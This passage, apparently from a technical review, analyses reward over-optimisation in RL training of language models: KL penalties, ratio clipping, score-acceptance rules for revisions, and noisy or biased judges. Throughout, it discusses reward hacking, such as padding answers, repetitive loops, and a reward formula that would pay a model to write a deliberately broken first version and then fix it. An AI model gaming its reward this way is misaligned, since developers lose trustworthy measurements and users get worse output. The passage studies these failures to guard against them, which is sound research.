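The KL penalty also depends on how far the policy has already learned to loop. While the policy still matches the reference model, an accidental loop is not penalised, because both models give it a probability of 0.0000001 and the logarithm of the ratio is zero. The first accidental loops therefore receive their full reward, and the penalty grows only as the updates make looping more likely.

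This also makes the KL term less useful for escaping maximum-length collapse. Inside a loop, the reference model would continue the loop too, so the term hardly encourages the policy to stop. It acts mainly on the few tokens where the loop begins, and GRPO's averaging dilutes that effect, since 16 nats spread over 8,000 tokens is 0.002 per token.

The KL penalty for fluent padding is even smaller than for a short loop. If the reference model would have ended the answer with a probability of 0.6 and the policy almost always adds another plausible paragraph, continuing adds about 0.9 nats, or a penalty of 0.05 points. In Singhal and colleagues' runs with a tripled KL penalty, answers on two of the three datasets stayed about as long as before, which is consistent with this.

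All of this is inferred from the formula and from language models' tendency to continue patterns, not measured in a real loop.

### The effect on the gold score

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty weights. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier but did not change its value at a given divergence, while the learned score there was higher. This widened the gap between the two scores, so a developer who watched only the learned score would have been more misled. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

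The penalty resembles early stopping because it stops the policy at a particular divergence. With the invented coefficients used earlier for the reinforcement learning law, the learned score rises by one point per unit of d, the square root of the divergence. If the penalty subtracts β·d², the total is highest at d = 1/(2β), and the policy settles there.

| Penalty weight | d at which the policy settles | Learned score | Gold score |
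|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 12.5 | −0.13 |

With a KL penalty weight of 0.11, the policy stays at its peak gold score, whereas with a weight of 0.04 it loses everything it gained. A developer can't tell from the learned score which weight is right, so choosing one requires the same gold measurements as choosing when to stop. The penalty is still useful in practice because a run with a suitable weight stays near the peak even if nobody stops it in time.

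### Distance from the start or from the data

The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but the reward model is reliable near its own training texts, which may differ from the reference model's outputs. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the policy's distance from those texts directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*.

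In one study, the reward model had a second output that predicted the next token in the preference data. Tokens to which this output gave a probability of practically zero were called unsupported. Each answer that appeared during training was compared with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The reward model's ranking of the two matched the gold score's 75.9% of the time when the answers contained only supported tokens, but 58.1% of the time when they contained unsupported tokens, which is not far above guessing.

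Dai and colleagues train PPO's value model, which predicts future reward, to give the lowest possible value after any unsupported token, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values, but a KL penalty penalises every departure from the reference model, including those towards answers that the reward model can judge well.

The experiment copied the synthetic set-up of Gao and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter model supplied the gold score and relabelled 30,000 comparisons. Three smaller reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, were trained on those labels, and a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained against each. With the new method, the gold score kept rising with the learned score for all three reward models, while most of the alternatives, which included PPO with and without a KL penalty, over-optimised. Across several penalty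 weights, the KL-penalised policies began to over-optimise at smaller divergences than the policy trained with the new method.

This supports the idea that the KL penalty's boundary is in the wrong place, although the gold score again came from a model. The new check probably has the same weakness as the KL penalty inside a repetitive loop. After several copies, a model fitted to the preference data would also assign high probability to another copy, so the check has to detect the loop when it starts.

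### Replacing the clip with a smooth penalty

Ratio clipping itself may contribute to padding. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the clipped objective with

r·A − (|A| / 2ε) · (r − 1)²

which also has its maximum at the edge of the allowed range but falls beyond it. The table gives the slope of each objective, which is the push on the token, for an advantage of +1 and an ε of 0.2.

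| r | Push with clipping | Push with the smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | +1 |
| 1.1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The smooth version shrinks a token's update as its probability ratio approaches the edge of the clipping range, and reverses the update if the ratio goes past it. The two versions are identical on the first update after sampling, as the first row shows.

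Çağatan and colleagues tested it with a learned score on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using two rollouts per prompt and an otherwise standard recipe. GPT-4.1 was the judge for both sets of win rates in the next table. The instruction test, IFEval, checks whether a model follows exact instructions. The last column is the average score on six tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

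| Training | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Instruction test | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Clipping, KL penalty | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| Clipping, no KL penalty | 16.4 | 8.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| Smooth, KL penalty | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Smooth, no KL penalty | 16.1 | 11.6 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

With clipping, answers grew longer as the learned score rose, especially when the KL penalty was weak or absent. With the smooth penalty, lengths stayed stable. The raw win rates are close, but after adjusting for length, the smooth penalty leads by 3 to 4 points. Length probably still accounts for some of the smooth models' wins, since the adjustment lowers their win rates by 4 to 6 points.

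Çağatan and colleagues read this as a real gain in quality, but part of it may come from slower learning. The learned score rose quickly and then levelled off with clipping, whereas it climbed gradually throughout the run with the smooth penalty. A clipped run stopped early might also have padded less and kept more of the starting model's abilities. Comparing the two methods at equal learned scores would separate these explanations.

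With checked rewards, the smooth version was more stable than clipping. The team trained 80 Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and varied how many times the algorithm reused each batch. GRPO with clipping became unstable at about 8 updates per batch and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The smooth version stayed stable for longer, but also broke down at 16 for two of the three model sizes. Final accuracy was similar on most tests, but the smooth version did worse on grade-school problems for the same two sizes, apparently because those models more often left answers incomplete or switched language.

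### When the reward is the policy's own confidence

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, studied four rewards that need neither a test nor a reward model. Each reward averages the policy's confidence in its next token over all the tokens of a rollout. Such a reward is easy to exploit. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has an average log probability of −1, adding 7,000 tokens of near-certain repetition raises the average to about −0.125 without improving the code.

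They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty on 6,753 programming problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens, then repeated the training with a KL penalty weight of 0.005. Each cell gives the result without the penalty, then with it. Accuracy is measured on LiveCodeBench.

| Confidence measure | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Final length (tokens) |
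|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform guess | 15.2 → 15.0 | 9.3 → 13.0 | 607 → 1,460 |
| Low entropy over the next token | 16.6 → 16.0 | 13.9 → 12.7 | 8,100 → 1,038 |
| Log probability of the chosen token | 15.1 → 15.3 | 13.9 → 14.2 | 8,000 → 1,170 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 15.0 → 15.9 | 13.3 → 14.1 | 8,180 → 1,170 |

In the last three rows, responses collapsed to the token limit without the penalty and to short answers with it. Final accuracy fell by 1.2 points with one of these rewards and rose by less than a point with the other two. The large gain in the first row comes from comparing a run that ended at step 200 with one that ended at step 80, so much of it may be due to the difference in training length.

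The switch from long to short answers is weaker evidence of the penalty's effect than it seems, because runs without a penalty also collapsed to short answers when they used 8 or 12 rollouts per prompt or a slightly different sampling temperature. In the same paper's main experiment, all four rewards led to answers of about 730 to 1,050 tokens by step 100, at what appear to be the same settings as the runs that reached 8,000 tokens. Jin and colleagues don't reconcile the two results. Whether a run collapses to long or short answers may depend partly on chance.

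The second reward in the table, already the worst case, did worse when rollouts were reused. With three passes over each batch instead of one, it led to answers of about 8,170 tokens and an accuracy of 8.3%. GRPO with checked rewards and a single pass kept its answers at about 5,300 tokens without any KL penalty. Three passes, with a clipping limit of 10, raised its accuracy from 15.4% to 17.7%. If that limit is the ε in the formula, this gain came with almost no per-token clipping.

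### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing models at different points in a run. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the penalty changed peak accuracy by less than a point in either direction, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty doesn't raise the best gold score a policy can reach. The penalty does change how far a run goes past its peak and in what direction. Comparing final models can therefore show a clear benefit even when comparing the best checkpoints shows none.

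The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the reward. If the learned score is reliable near the reference model, keeping the policy there protects quality. If degenerate text gets the highest reward, as with the confidence rewards, the penalty can delay or redirect the collapse, but the incentive to produce such text remains. With checked rewards, length alone does not increase the reward, and a run may stay stable without any penalty.

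The penalties also differed in strength. Jin and colleagues used a weight of 0.005, the minimum Verma recommends to counter repetition, and answers still collapsed to little more than 1,000 tokens. The KL penalty that Motwani and colleagues tried, by contrast, was too strong for their task.

The studies also measured different things. Zheng and colleagues mainly sought stable training, while Gao and colleagues and Dai and colleagues tracked a gold score from a larger model. The choice of measure matters even within one experiment. In Çağatan and colleagues' results, adding a KL penalty to clipping lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 8.2 to 7.3, but raised the instruction test score by 2.9 points and general ability by 2.6. A developer who looked only at the win rate would have dropped the penalty and lost gains in abilities that the reward model did not score.

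## Accepting only revisions that raise the score

Ratio clipping and the KL penalty limit how far an update moves the policy. An acceptance rule acts earlier, by filtering the revisions used in the update. The protection it gives depends on how the reward combines the scores of several versions and how reliably a higher score indicates a better revision.

### Why an accepted revision pays

ReLook's reward for a rollout is the mean of its round scores, multiplied by the length factor. Suppose a rollout already has k accepted versions with a mean score of m. A further version with score s changes the mean by

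(s − m) / (k + 1).

The rule accepts the new version only if its score s exceeds the best earlier score. The best earlier score is never below the mean of the earlier scores, so every accepted revision raises the mean. For example, if the earlier scores are 60 and 70, a third version that scores 71 raises the mean from 65 to 67.

If the policy keeps every revision, a bad one can lower its reward. Suppose first versions score 60, and a revision scores 70 four times out of ten and 45 otherwise. The expected rewards are:

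| What happens to the rollout | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| No revision | 60.0 |
| One revision, kept whatever it scores | 57.5 |
| One revision, accepted only if better, one attempt | 62.0 |
| One revision, accepted only if better, up to ten attempts | 65.0 |

In the second row, rollouts that request feedback score lower on average than those that don't, so the updates teach the policy to stop revising, even though four revisions in ten would have helped. When only revisions that raise the score are accepted, a request can't lower the mean, so the updates don't discourage requests. Before adopting this rule, Li and colleagues tried penalising bad revisions and saw the policy revise less in this way.

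The rule also doesn't penalise the policy for pointless revisions. A revision that gains one point still raises the reward, and rejected attempts don't count towards the rollout's length. Rejected attempts do use compute, and a rollout with three versions can need 21 rounds of rendering and judging, one for the first version and up to ten for each of the two revisions.

The length factor can reverse the incentive to revise. For a first version that scores 60, a perfect revision scores 100 and raises the mean to 80, a third more than before. If the whole rollout is longer than 12,500 tokens, the length factor falls below 0.75 and cancels that gain. For a first version that scores 80, the gain is cancelled at about 12,200 tokens. Beyond those lengths even a perfect revision lowers the reward, so a policy that writes long pages learns not to revise them.

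### Paying for the change in quality

Developers can also keep every revision and put the change in quality into the reward. Two recent methods do this, both with checked rewards.

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to write a program, reflect on it and rewrite it. Unit tests score every version during training. For a rollout with one revision, the reward has three main parts:

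- 1.5 points if the final version passes all tests,
- up to 0.25 points more or less, depending on whether the revision raised or lowered the share of tests passed, and
- the change in that share, from −1 to 1.

Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer a question, judge their own answer, and revise it if they judge it wrong. They gave 1 point for a correct final answer and deducted 0.1 points for a revision that fixed a wrong answer, 0.3 for one that left it wrong, and 0.5 for any revision of a correct answer.

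The table compares these rewards with a mean of round scores, for answers scored as right (1) or wrong (0). It uses the published weights and leaves out the points for correct formatting.

| First answer and revision | Mean, every revision kept | Mean, with acceptance rule | *ReflexiCoder* | *Structured Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no revision | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Wrong, no revision | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
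| Wrong, then right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.9 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 1 | 1.51 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.3 |
| Right, then wrong | 0.5 | 1 | −1.25 | −0.5 |

In the ReflexiCoder column, a program that fails and is then fixed receives almost twice the reward of one that works from the start. Jiang and colleagues write that the best reward goes to rollouts whose first solution is already correct, but their published weights give the best reward to rollouts that start with a failure. A policy could therefore increase its reward by writing a broken first version and then fixing it.

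There is no sign that the model learned to fail deliberately on its first version. After training, it solves 52.2% of LiveCodeBench problems in a single attempt, up from 37.8% before. However, this test was run without the system prompt that makes the model revise, so it can't show whether first versions got worse in rollouts that include a revision. Deliberate failure may also be hard to learn, since the model would have to write code that fails and then repair it reliably.

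The other three reward columns don't have this problem. A poor first version lowers the mean of the scores, with or without the acceptance rule, and *Structured Reasoning* gives a slightly lower reward for a fix than for a correct first answer.

Han and colleagues set out to reward successful corrections, but their published settings apply a penalty to every revision. Revising an answer that is certainly wrong raises the expected reward only if the chance of fixing it is above 25%, and the threshold is higher if the answer might already be right. The format rules require a revision whenever the model judges its answer wrong, so the model can avoid the penalty only by approving the answer. The second stage of training, which introduces the penalty, does not reward accurate self-judgement, so a policy that rarely fixes its mistakes could learn to approve answers it would otherwise have judged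 wrong. The published measurements of self-judgement, which show accuracy rising from 56% to 87% for the 7-billion-parameter model, were taken before that stage.

These details help explain why a punishment for bad revisions failed in ReLook but not in the other two methods. ReLook's policy could escape the punishment by not requesting feedback. ReflexiCoder's reward formula assumes at least one revision, so its policy can't opt out. Han and colleagues were partly aiming for fewer revisions, and their 3-billion-parameter model's answers to one set of mathematics problems became almost 50% shorter.

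Jiang and colleagues also trained a model without the term for the direction of change. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Without the term | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8 | 39.2 | 52.2 |
| CodeForces | 23.7 | 34.1 | 37.3 |

Removing the term lowers the score by 13 points on LiveCodeBench and by 0.3 to 3.2 points on the other three benchmarks. The term may matter more for some kinds of problem, but the experiment doesn't show why the effect is so uneven.

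The gains from *Structured Reasoning* are smaller. Across eight tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0%, compared with 46.6% for plain GRPO. Han and colleagues didn't test the revision penalties separately from the two-stage training, and neither study tried an acceptance rule.

Both rewards would be riskier with a learned score. The difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either one. A policy could also gain from any flaw that makes the judge underrate its first version or overrate its final one.

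### What the update learns from selected rollouts

GRPO's update is correct on average only if the rollouts are sampled from the policy. An acceptance rule breaks this condition because it removes failed revisions from the training data. If one attempt in five passes, accepted revisions appear in the data far more often than the policy writes them.

Failed revisions are useful in ordinary training, as a simplified policy shows. Suppose it writes a good revision with probability 0.2 and a bad one with probability 0.8, and training adjusts its preference for good ones. If every revision stays in the data, the average push towards good revisions is

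0.2 · 0.8 · (advantage with a good revision − advantage with a bad one).

Only the difference between the two advantages matters. If the rule discards bad revisions and allows ten attempts, 89% of rounds produce a good revision, and the average push is

0.89 · 0.8 · (advantage with a good revision).

The update from each rollout now depends on how the whole rollout compares with its group. In the table, a good revision gives an advantage one point higher than a bad one, whether the first version was weak or strong.

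| First version | Advantage, good revision | Advantage, bad revision | Push, all revisions kept | Push, acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| Strong | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.16 | +1.07 |

With the rule, the update strongly encourages good revisions of strong pages but discourages good revisions of weak pages, because the rollouts that start from weak pages still finish below their group's mean. If half of the revisions start from weak pages and half from strong ones, the average push is +0.36, more than twice as strong as without the rule. If more than three quarters start from weak pages, the average push is negative, and the policy gets worse at revising.

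If every accepted revision has the same advantage A, the average update is A times the gradient of log p, where p is the chance that a single attempt is accepted. But in ordinary sampling, equal advantages give an average update of zero.

Li and colleagues do not use either of two possible remedies. The first is to keep the rejected attempts in the training data with their own low scores, so that the update can compare them with the accepted ones. The second is to base the advantage of a revision's tokens on how much the revision improved the page, instead of using the advantage of the whole rollout.

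The rule also changes which pages the policy is trained to revise. During training, every revision starts from the best version so far. After training, ReLook can run without the judge, and then nothing rejects a bad revision. The next revision starts from a page that has just got worse, which never happens in training. Li and colleagues list a related limitation, that the rule might reduce exploration on difficult tasks.

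### Accepting noise

A revision can pass on a lucky score even if the policy's revisions never change the quality of the page. Suppose each version's score is the same true quality plus independent noise, and the noise is continuous, so exact ties don't occur. ReLook's rule allows ten attempts to beat the first score. All of them fail only if the first score is the highest of the eleven, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that the rule accepts a revision is therefore

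1 − 1/11 = 10/11, or about 91%.

The size of the noise does not change the result, whether the judge's scores vary by a hundredth of a point or by ten points.

A second revision is less likely to be accepted, because it has to beat a score that already beat an earlier one. The chance of two accepted revisions in a row is still about 70%. A policy whose revisions change nothing would get an average of 1.6 accepted in two rounds. ReLook's policy settled at about two rounds, but that isn't by itself evidence that the revisions improved the pages.

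The noise also inflates the reward. If a judge's scores for pages of equal quality are spread evenly between 60 and 70, the average first score is 65. After one round of up to ten attempts, the average best score is 67.5 and the average reward is 66.2, although no page has improved.

A revision can make the page worse and still pass. Suppose the noise in the score is normally distributed and every revision lowers the true quality by one standard deviation of that noise. A single attempt then passes 24% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts passes about 68% of the time.

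A mistakenly high score can also block later improvements. If a page that deserves 60 gets 72, a revision that the judge correctly scores at 68 is rejected.

Ties reduce these rates, because the rule requires a strictly higher score. For a judge that picks one of five whole scores at random, the chance of accepting a revision within ten attempts drops from 91% to 78%.

The calculation assumes that the noise is independent across attempts. The problem also arises with a judge that always gives the same text the same score, because every attempt is a new text, and reward models can give quite different scores to texts that differ only in wording.

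Revisions that make no difference are probably common. Han and colleagues found that over 90% of the revisions in the long reasoning of four large reasoning models did not change whether the answer was correct. Those models were revising mathematical reasoning within a single pass, without a judge's comments, so a policy that sees comments on a screenshot may do better.

### What a stricter rule costs

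Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, measured how often acceptance rules let through changes that do nothing. They studied programs that automatically rewrite a skill, a short text of instructions for an agent. One model proposes an edit, the agent tries a small set of tasks with it, and the program keeps the edit if the agent solves more tasks. Scripts and other automatic checks decide whether the agent solved a task, but the score is still noisy because the agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

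They estimated how likely the agent was to solve each task with the original instructions, then simulated candidates identical to their parents and candidates that really would solve two more tasks. The three benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.1 (9 tasks for testing edits), τ³-bench (30 customer-service tasks) and AutomationBench (30 business workflows). Cells with three figures list them in that order.

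| Rule for accepting an edit | Unchanged edits accepted | Real gains of two tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score in one run | 24%, 41%, 39% | – |
| Lead of at least 2, 5 or 4 tasks in one run | 2.7% to 3.2% | 14% to 21% on the two larger sets |
| Higher score in one run, repeated in a second run | 6.4%, 17.1%, 15.2% | 94%, 55%, 62% |
| Higher total over three runs | 34% to 45% | – |

With continuous scores, a single comparison would accept an unchanged candidate half the time. The rates of 24% to 41% are lower because counts of solved tasks often tie. Summing three runs makes ties rarer, so this rule accepts more unchanged candidates than a single run does, even though it uses three times as much data.

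Requiring a repeated win cuts false acceptances by more than half, but on the two larger sets it also rejects about 40% of real gains. Requiring a large minimum lead nearly eliminates false acceptances but rejects about 80% of real gains. It would also have rejected 29 of the 30 edits that the optimisers kept with one of the two models.

A rule like ReLook's would need an even stricter test, because it allows ten attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of passing by luck, independently of the others, at least one would pass in 40% of rounds. At the repeated-win rates in the table, the figure would be between 48% and 85%. Developers could instead require a minimum margin over the first score. If the judge's noise is normally distributed and quality is unchanged, the margin has to be about 3.5 standard deviations of that noise to keep the chance of any false acceptance in ten attempts to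 5%. A revision with a real gain of two standard deviations would then pass on a single attempt only 15% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also ran three published optimisers with two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, and the accepted edits produced 16 rewritten skills. On new tasks, these were on average 0.1 percentage points better than the original. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of the optimisers had shown gains of 3 to 17 points on the tasks they used for selection. Replaying the same acceptance rules with unchanged candidates produced gains at least that large with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.94.

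Part of this inflation came from an unlucky starting score. The DeepSeek runs of these two optimisers started from the lowest stored score for the original instructions, which had solved one to five more tasks in other runs. When Zhou and colleagues drew the starting score at random instead, unchanged candidates rarely reached the gains reported on τ³-bench (probabilities of 0.02 to 0.17). A developer can remove this source of error with little extra computation by scoring the starting version several times.

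The rewritten skills also made the agent read about 16% more text per task. Accepted and rejected edits increased reading by about the same amount, because edits were judged on success alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping the parent skill unless the revision's gain exceeds what selection alone produces, and choosing whichever requires less reading when their success rates are too close to separate. A version of this rule for training would keep the shorter text when two scores differ by less than the judge's noise.

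### When the judge is wrong

Scoring a revision twice helps catch random scoring errors but not consistent ones. If a judge always overrates ornate closing paragraphs, a revision that adds one wins the second comparison too.

An acceptance rule guarantees only that the learned scores of accepted versions rise. The learned score is the gold score plus an error, so a revision that lowers the gold score by 5 points is still accepted if the error grows by 6. Suppose the changes in the gold score and in the error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. If both have the same standard deviation, 25% of accepted revisions are worse than the version they replace, and on average half of each rise in the learned score comes from a higher gold score. If the error's standard deviation is three times as large, 40% of accepted revisions are worse, and on average only a tenth of the rise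 comes from a higher gold score.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports consistent errors of this kind in an experiment with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One model, the judge, commented on each essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and a second copy of the same model rewrote the essay in response, five times in a row. They ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. Three people rated each version against the judge's criteria, without seeing the earlier versions. No model was trained, so any divergence between the judge's scores and the human ratings came from the rewriting alone.

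With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge then scored the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did. At the last rewrite, human ratings fell while the judge's scores stayed high. Human ratings kept rising along with the judge's only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human ratings levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few.

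The divergence was weaker with GPT-4, whose later essays also improved according to people. It depended strongly on what the two copies could see:

- When the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier versions, their scores diverged from the human ratings, and more so with three earlier versions than with one.
- When they saw different numbers of earlier versions, the gap was no longer statistically significant.
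- When the same model scored each GPT-3.5 essay on its own, without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ratings.

Pan and colleagues suspect that an author and judge built on the same model misread the criteria in the same way, and that a shared history strengthens the effect. In their experiment, each rewrite replaced the last whether or not its score rose. A rule accepting only higher-scoring rewrites would probably have accepted most of the early ones, because the judge's scores rose. At the last rewrite, the judge's average was flat while the human average fell, so the rule would have rejected some harmful rewrites and accepted others.

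The result suggests an easy precaution, which is to take the acceptance score from a judge that sees only the current version. ReLook already does this, using a different model from the policy as the judge. However, the essay experiment tested the isolated judge only on texts written for another judge. It doesn't show whether the isolated judge would stay accurate if a policy trained against it for many steps.

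### The retry limit as a cap on selection

Allowing ten attempts per round is a mild form of best-of-n sampling. Best-of-10 sampling moves the output distribution by 1.4 nats. ReLook's rule stops at the first candidate that beats the current best, instead of scoring all ten, and moves the distribution of outcomes by at most about 1.1 nats per round compared with a single attempt. This maximum occurs when about one attempt in five passes. With 100 attempts, the maximum is a little over 3 nats.

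Accepting only revisions that raise the score is least reliable when improvements are rare, because a higher score is then most likely to be a mistake. Suppose 1% of revisions are real improvements, which the judge always scores higher, and the judge wrongly gives a higher score to 5% of the others. About 83% of the accepted revisions would then not be improvements.

| Attempts allowed | Real improvement accepted | False improvement accepted | Nothing accepted |
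|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | 0% |

About one in six accepted revisions is a real improvement whatever the limit on attempts, so allowing more attempts doesn't make acceptances less reliable. But some rounds that would have ended without a change then end in an accepted revision, which is usually a false improvement. If 20% of revisions were real improvements, five in six accepted revisions would be real, and more attempts would mostly help. A low limit therefore suits a policy that has little left to gain from revising, and developers could lower the limit as training proceeds.

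The cap applies within each round. Training moves the policy towards the accepted revisions, and the next round selects again from the changed policy. As with ratio clipping, limiting each step doesn't limit how far the policy moves over a whole run.

Some methods also limit the number of revisions. ReLook stops after three rounds. Jiang and colleagues leave up to five revisions unpenalised, then multiply the reward by 0.78 for a sixth, 0.65 for a seventh and 0.50 for an eighth. Removing this penalty from training changed accuracy by less than 2 points on every benchmark. Their reward also included a bonus of 1 point divided by the number of revisions, which already made a single revision the best choice. The trained model revised exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of 1,140 BigCodeBench problems. The reward formula would produce this behaviour regardless of how many revisions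 a problem needed, although Jiang and colleagues read it as disciplined.

### Acceptance rules outside training

Some systems use acceptance rules only to choose an output, without training on the result. These systems have the same selection problems, but a mistake affects one output instead of changing the model.

*Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) translates mathematical theorems and proofs from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Several models propose translations in each round, and the system keeps the one with the highest score if it beats the best so far. The score combines Lean's check of whether the formal proof is valid with language models' judgements of whether the translation preserves the logic, represents the mathematics accurately and is clearly written. If the proof is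 invalid, the system multiplies the language models' scores by 0.001, so an invalid translation practically never beats a valid one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that each accepted step either doesn't lower the true quality or raises a lower bound on it. The proof assumes that each judge's overestimate stays within a known margin with high probability. The lower bound is the score minus these fixed margins, so it rises whenever the score does. The true quality can still fall while staying above the bound. For example, if the total margin is 0.10 and the score rises from 0.80 to 0.82, the bound rises from 0.70 to 0.72, but the true quality could have dropped from 0.85 to 0.73.

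Choosing among several candidates also weakens the assumption about margins. If each of 20 candidates independently has a 5% chance of being overestimated by more than the margin, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. The rule picks the highest score, so it is more likely to pick that candidate than any particular one of the others.

After six rounds, Lean accepted 100% of the formal proofs on the miniF2F benchmark and 78% on the harder ProofNet. The overall scores were 90% and 52%. These scores come from the same kind of judge that selected the translations, so accepting only higher-scoring revisions would be enough to make them rise. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had a second judge model and a human expert rate the translations. Lean's acceptance rates don't depend on any model's judgement, although a valid proof can still prove the wrong theorem.

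*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares the values that a model endorses when asked directly with the values in the advice it gives. One version of its system checks the model's reasoning against a target list of values, has another model repair the reasoning, and generates new advice. It stops when the match reaches a fixed threshold or after a set number of rounds. Unlike ReLook's rule, a threshold doesn't reward small gains over the last score, so the system stops selecting once the advice is good enough.

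The judge that detects values agrees only moderately with human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human annotators reached 0.75 when they marked which values were present and 0.81 when they also marked the stance taken. The same judge supplies both the check inside the system and the alignment scores, so a rise in those scores can partly reflect the judge's errors. Rewriting the final advice directly raised the scores more, and more reliably, than repairing the reasoning first.

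### Repairing or starting again

An acceptance rule can also choose between fresh attempts. ReLook draws up to ten revisions of the same page but never writes a new page from scratch. A fresh attempt is a better use of a sample when it is more likely than a revision to produce a good page. For example, a model that succeeds on 30% of fresh attempts and fixes 10% of its failures should start again after a failure.

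Small models may be in that position. Jiang and colleagues trained models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with the same reward. The smallest model's reward for improving its code fell below zero early in training and stayed there, which suggests that its revisions tended to do harm or nothing. For models with at least 4 billion parameters, this reward became positive and remained so. Even for the 8-billion-parameter model, revising added little to the gains from training, raising accuracy by 0.2 to 1.9 points on the seven benchmarks.

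Zhou and colleagues cite a controlled study of programs that rewrite the software around an agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, these programs did no better than running the unmodified agent more times with the same budget, but they beat a search method on long games.

Unlike repair, starting again requires a way to choose among the attempts. ReflexiCoder has no tests when a user asks for code, so it could produce several programs but couldn't reliably choose one. During training, the tests or the judge are available, so developers could let the policy choose between revising and restarting, then apply the same acceptance rule to both.
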